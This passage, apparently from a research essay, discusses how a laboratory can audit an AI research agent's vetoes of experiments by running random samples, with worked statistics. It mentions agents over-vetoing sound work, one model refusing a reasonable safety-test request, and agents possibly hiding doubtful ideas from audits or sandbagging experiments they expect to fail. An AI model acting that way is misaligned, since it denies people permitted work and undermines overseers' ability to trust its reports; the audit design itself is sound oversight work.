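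Asking the same model twice is even less informative, because a model can be consistent without being accurate. In Im's main comparison, the judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%.

Fixed code doesn't share a model's blind spots, but it often relies on what the agent has written. If the agent doesn't notice a confound, it will fill in the form as if there were none, and the code will accept the form. A laboratory could measure how much a checker adds by planting known flaws in otherwise sound designs and counting how many the agent misses, how many the checker misses, and how many both miss.

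### Who checks the vetoes

By planting flaws in experiment designs, a laboratory can measure how many bad designs a checker catches, but not how many of its vetoes were wrong. To measure that, the laboratory can run a random sample of the vetoed experiments anyway.

Suppose an agent vetoes 300 of 1,000 designs, and 500 of the 700 that run turn out useful. The vetoes could have blocked up to 37.5% of the useful experiments. The laboratory then picks 20 of the vetoed designs at random and runs them, and four turn out useful. The best estimate is that 20% of the vetoes were false, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 44%.

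If 20% of all 300 vetoes were wrong, the agent vetoed 60 of 560 useful experiments, or about 11%. Given the interval, that share could be anywhere from 3% to 21%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than before. If every experiment takes the same computing time, the audit uses less than 7% of the time that the vetoes saved. Auditing 200 designs and finding 40 sound would narrow the interval for false vetoes to about 15% to 26%, but would use two thirds of the time saved.

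A small audit that finds no false vetoes is also weak evidence. If none of the 20 had proved sound, up to about 17% of the vetoes could still have been false.

The sample of vetoed experiments has to be random. If people choose which vetoes to test, they'll tend to pick the ones that already look wrong, and the estimate of how often vetoes are wrong will be too high. A program should therefore draw the sample after the agent has logged its vetoes. Someone other than that agent should run the experiments, because an agent that expects a design to fail may put little effort into it.

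Running an experiment doesn't always settle whether it was sound. The duplicates experiment will produce six scores even if unequal training makes them impossible to interpret. Somebody has to judge the design and the result together, preferably without knowing that the agent vetoed the experiment. The laboratory could hide the veto by mixing audited experiments with approved ones before grading.

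Audits can also change the agent's behaviour, as the announced gate did. An agent that knows about the audits might veto more carefully, or it might stop recording doubtful ideas so that nobody can sample them. The measured rate would miss those unrecorded ideas because it covers only logged vetoes.

#### Experiments that should stay cancelled

A laboratory should not run a vetoed experiment just to test the agent's judgement if the experiment could injure someone, create a dangerous organism or chemical, attack outside computer systems, expose private data, or destroy irreplaceable samples or records. People can instead review the agent's reasons and sometimes test a harmless version in a sandbox.

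The agent shouldn't decide which vetoes are exempt from the audit, because it could then protect any veto by calling the experiment dangerous. It might do so sincerely. Claude Opus 4.6 classed a reasonable request about safety tests as harmful and refused it. People should define the exempt categories in advance and check the cases the agent puts in them.

Exempt vetoes make the rate of false vetoes uncertain. If 50 of the 300 vetoes are exempt and 20% of the other 250 are false, the agent has made between 50 and 100 false vetoes, a rate of 17% to 33% before allowing for sampling error.

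#### What existing systems do

Neither Fujimura's system nor OmniScientist runs a random sample of the ideas its agent discarded. Fujimura publishes the records of every run, so another laboratory could draw a sample from the 72 questions its agent didn't pursue.

The closest example comes from Zhao and colleagues, although they were assessing gates before introducing them, not checking an agent's vetoes. They first recorded 7,200 tasks with nothing blocked, saving the sandbox's state before every high-scoring command. For each task that a proposed retry gate would have interrupted, they restored the saved state, refused the command and let the agent continue, so they could compare what happened with and without the block. Their predictions of how often agents would break the rules were within 1.5 percentage points of the rates they observed when they ran the gates live. They also show that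 running a random sample of the interrupted tasks can replace running all of them.

This method suits experiments that an agent stops mid-run. If the agent ends training runs early, the laboratory can save the partly trained models and later resume a random sample of the runs. Auditing early stops would then take much less computing time than auditing vetoes, because vetoed experiments have to be run from the beginning.
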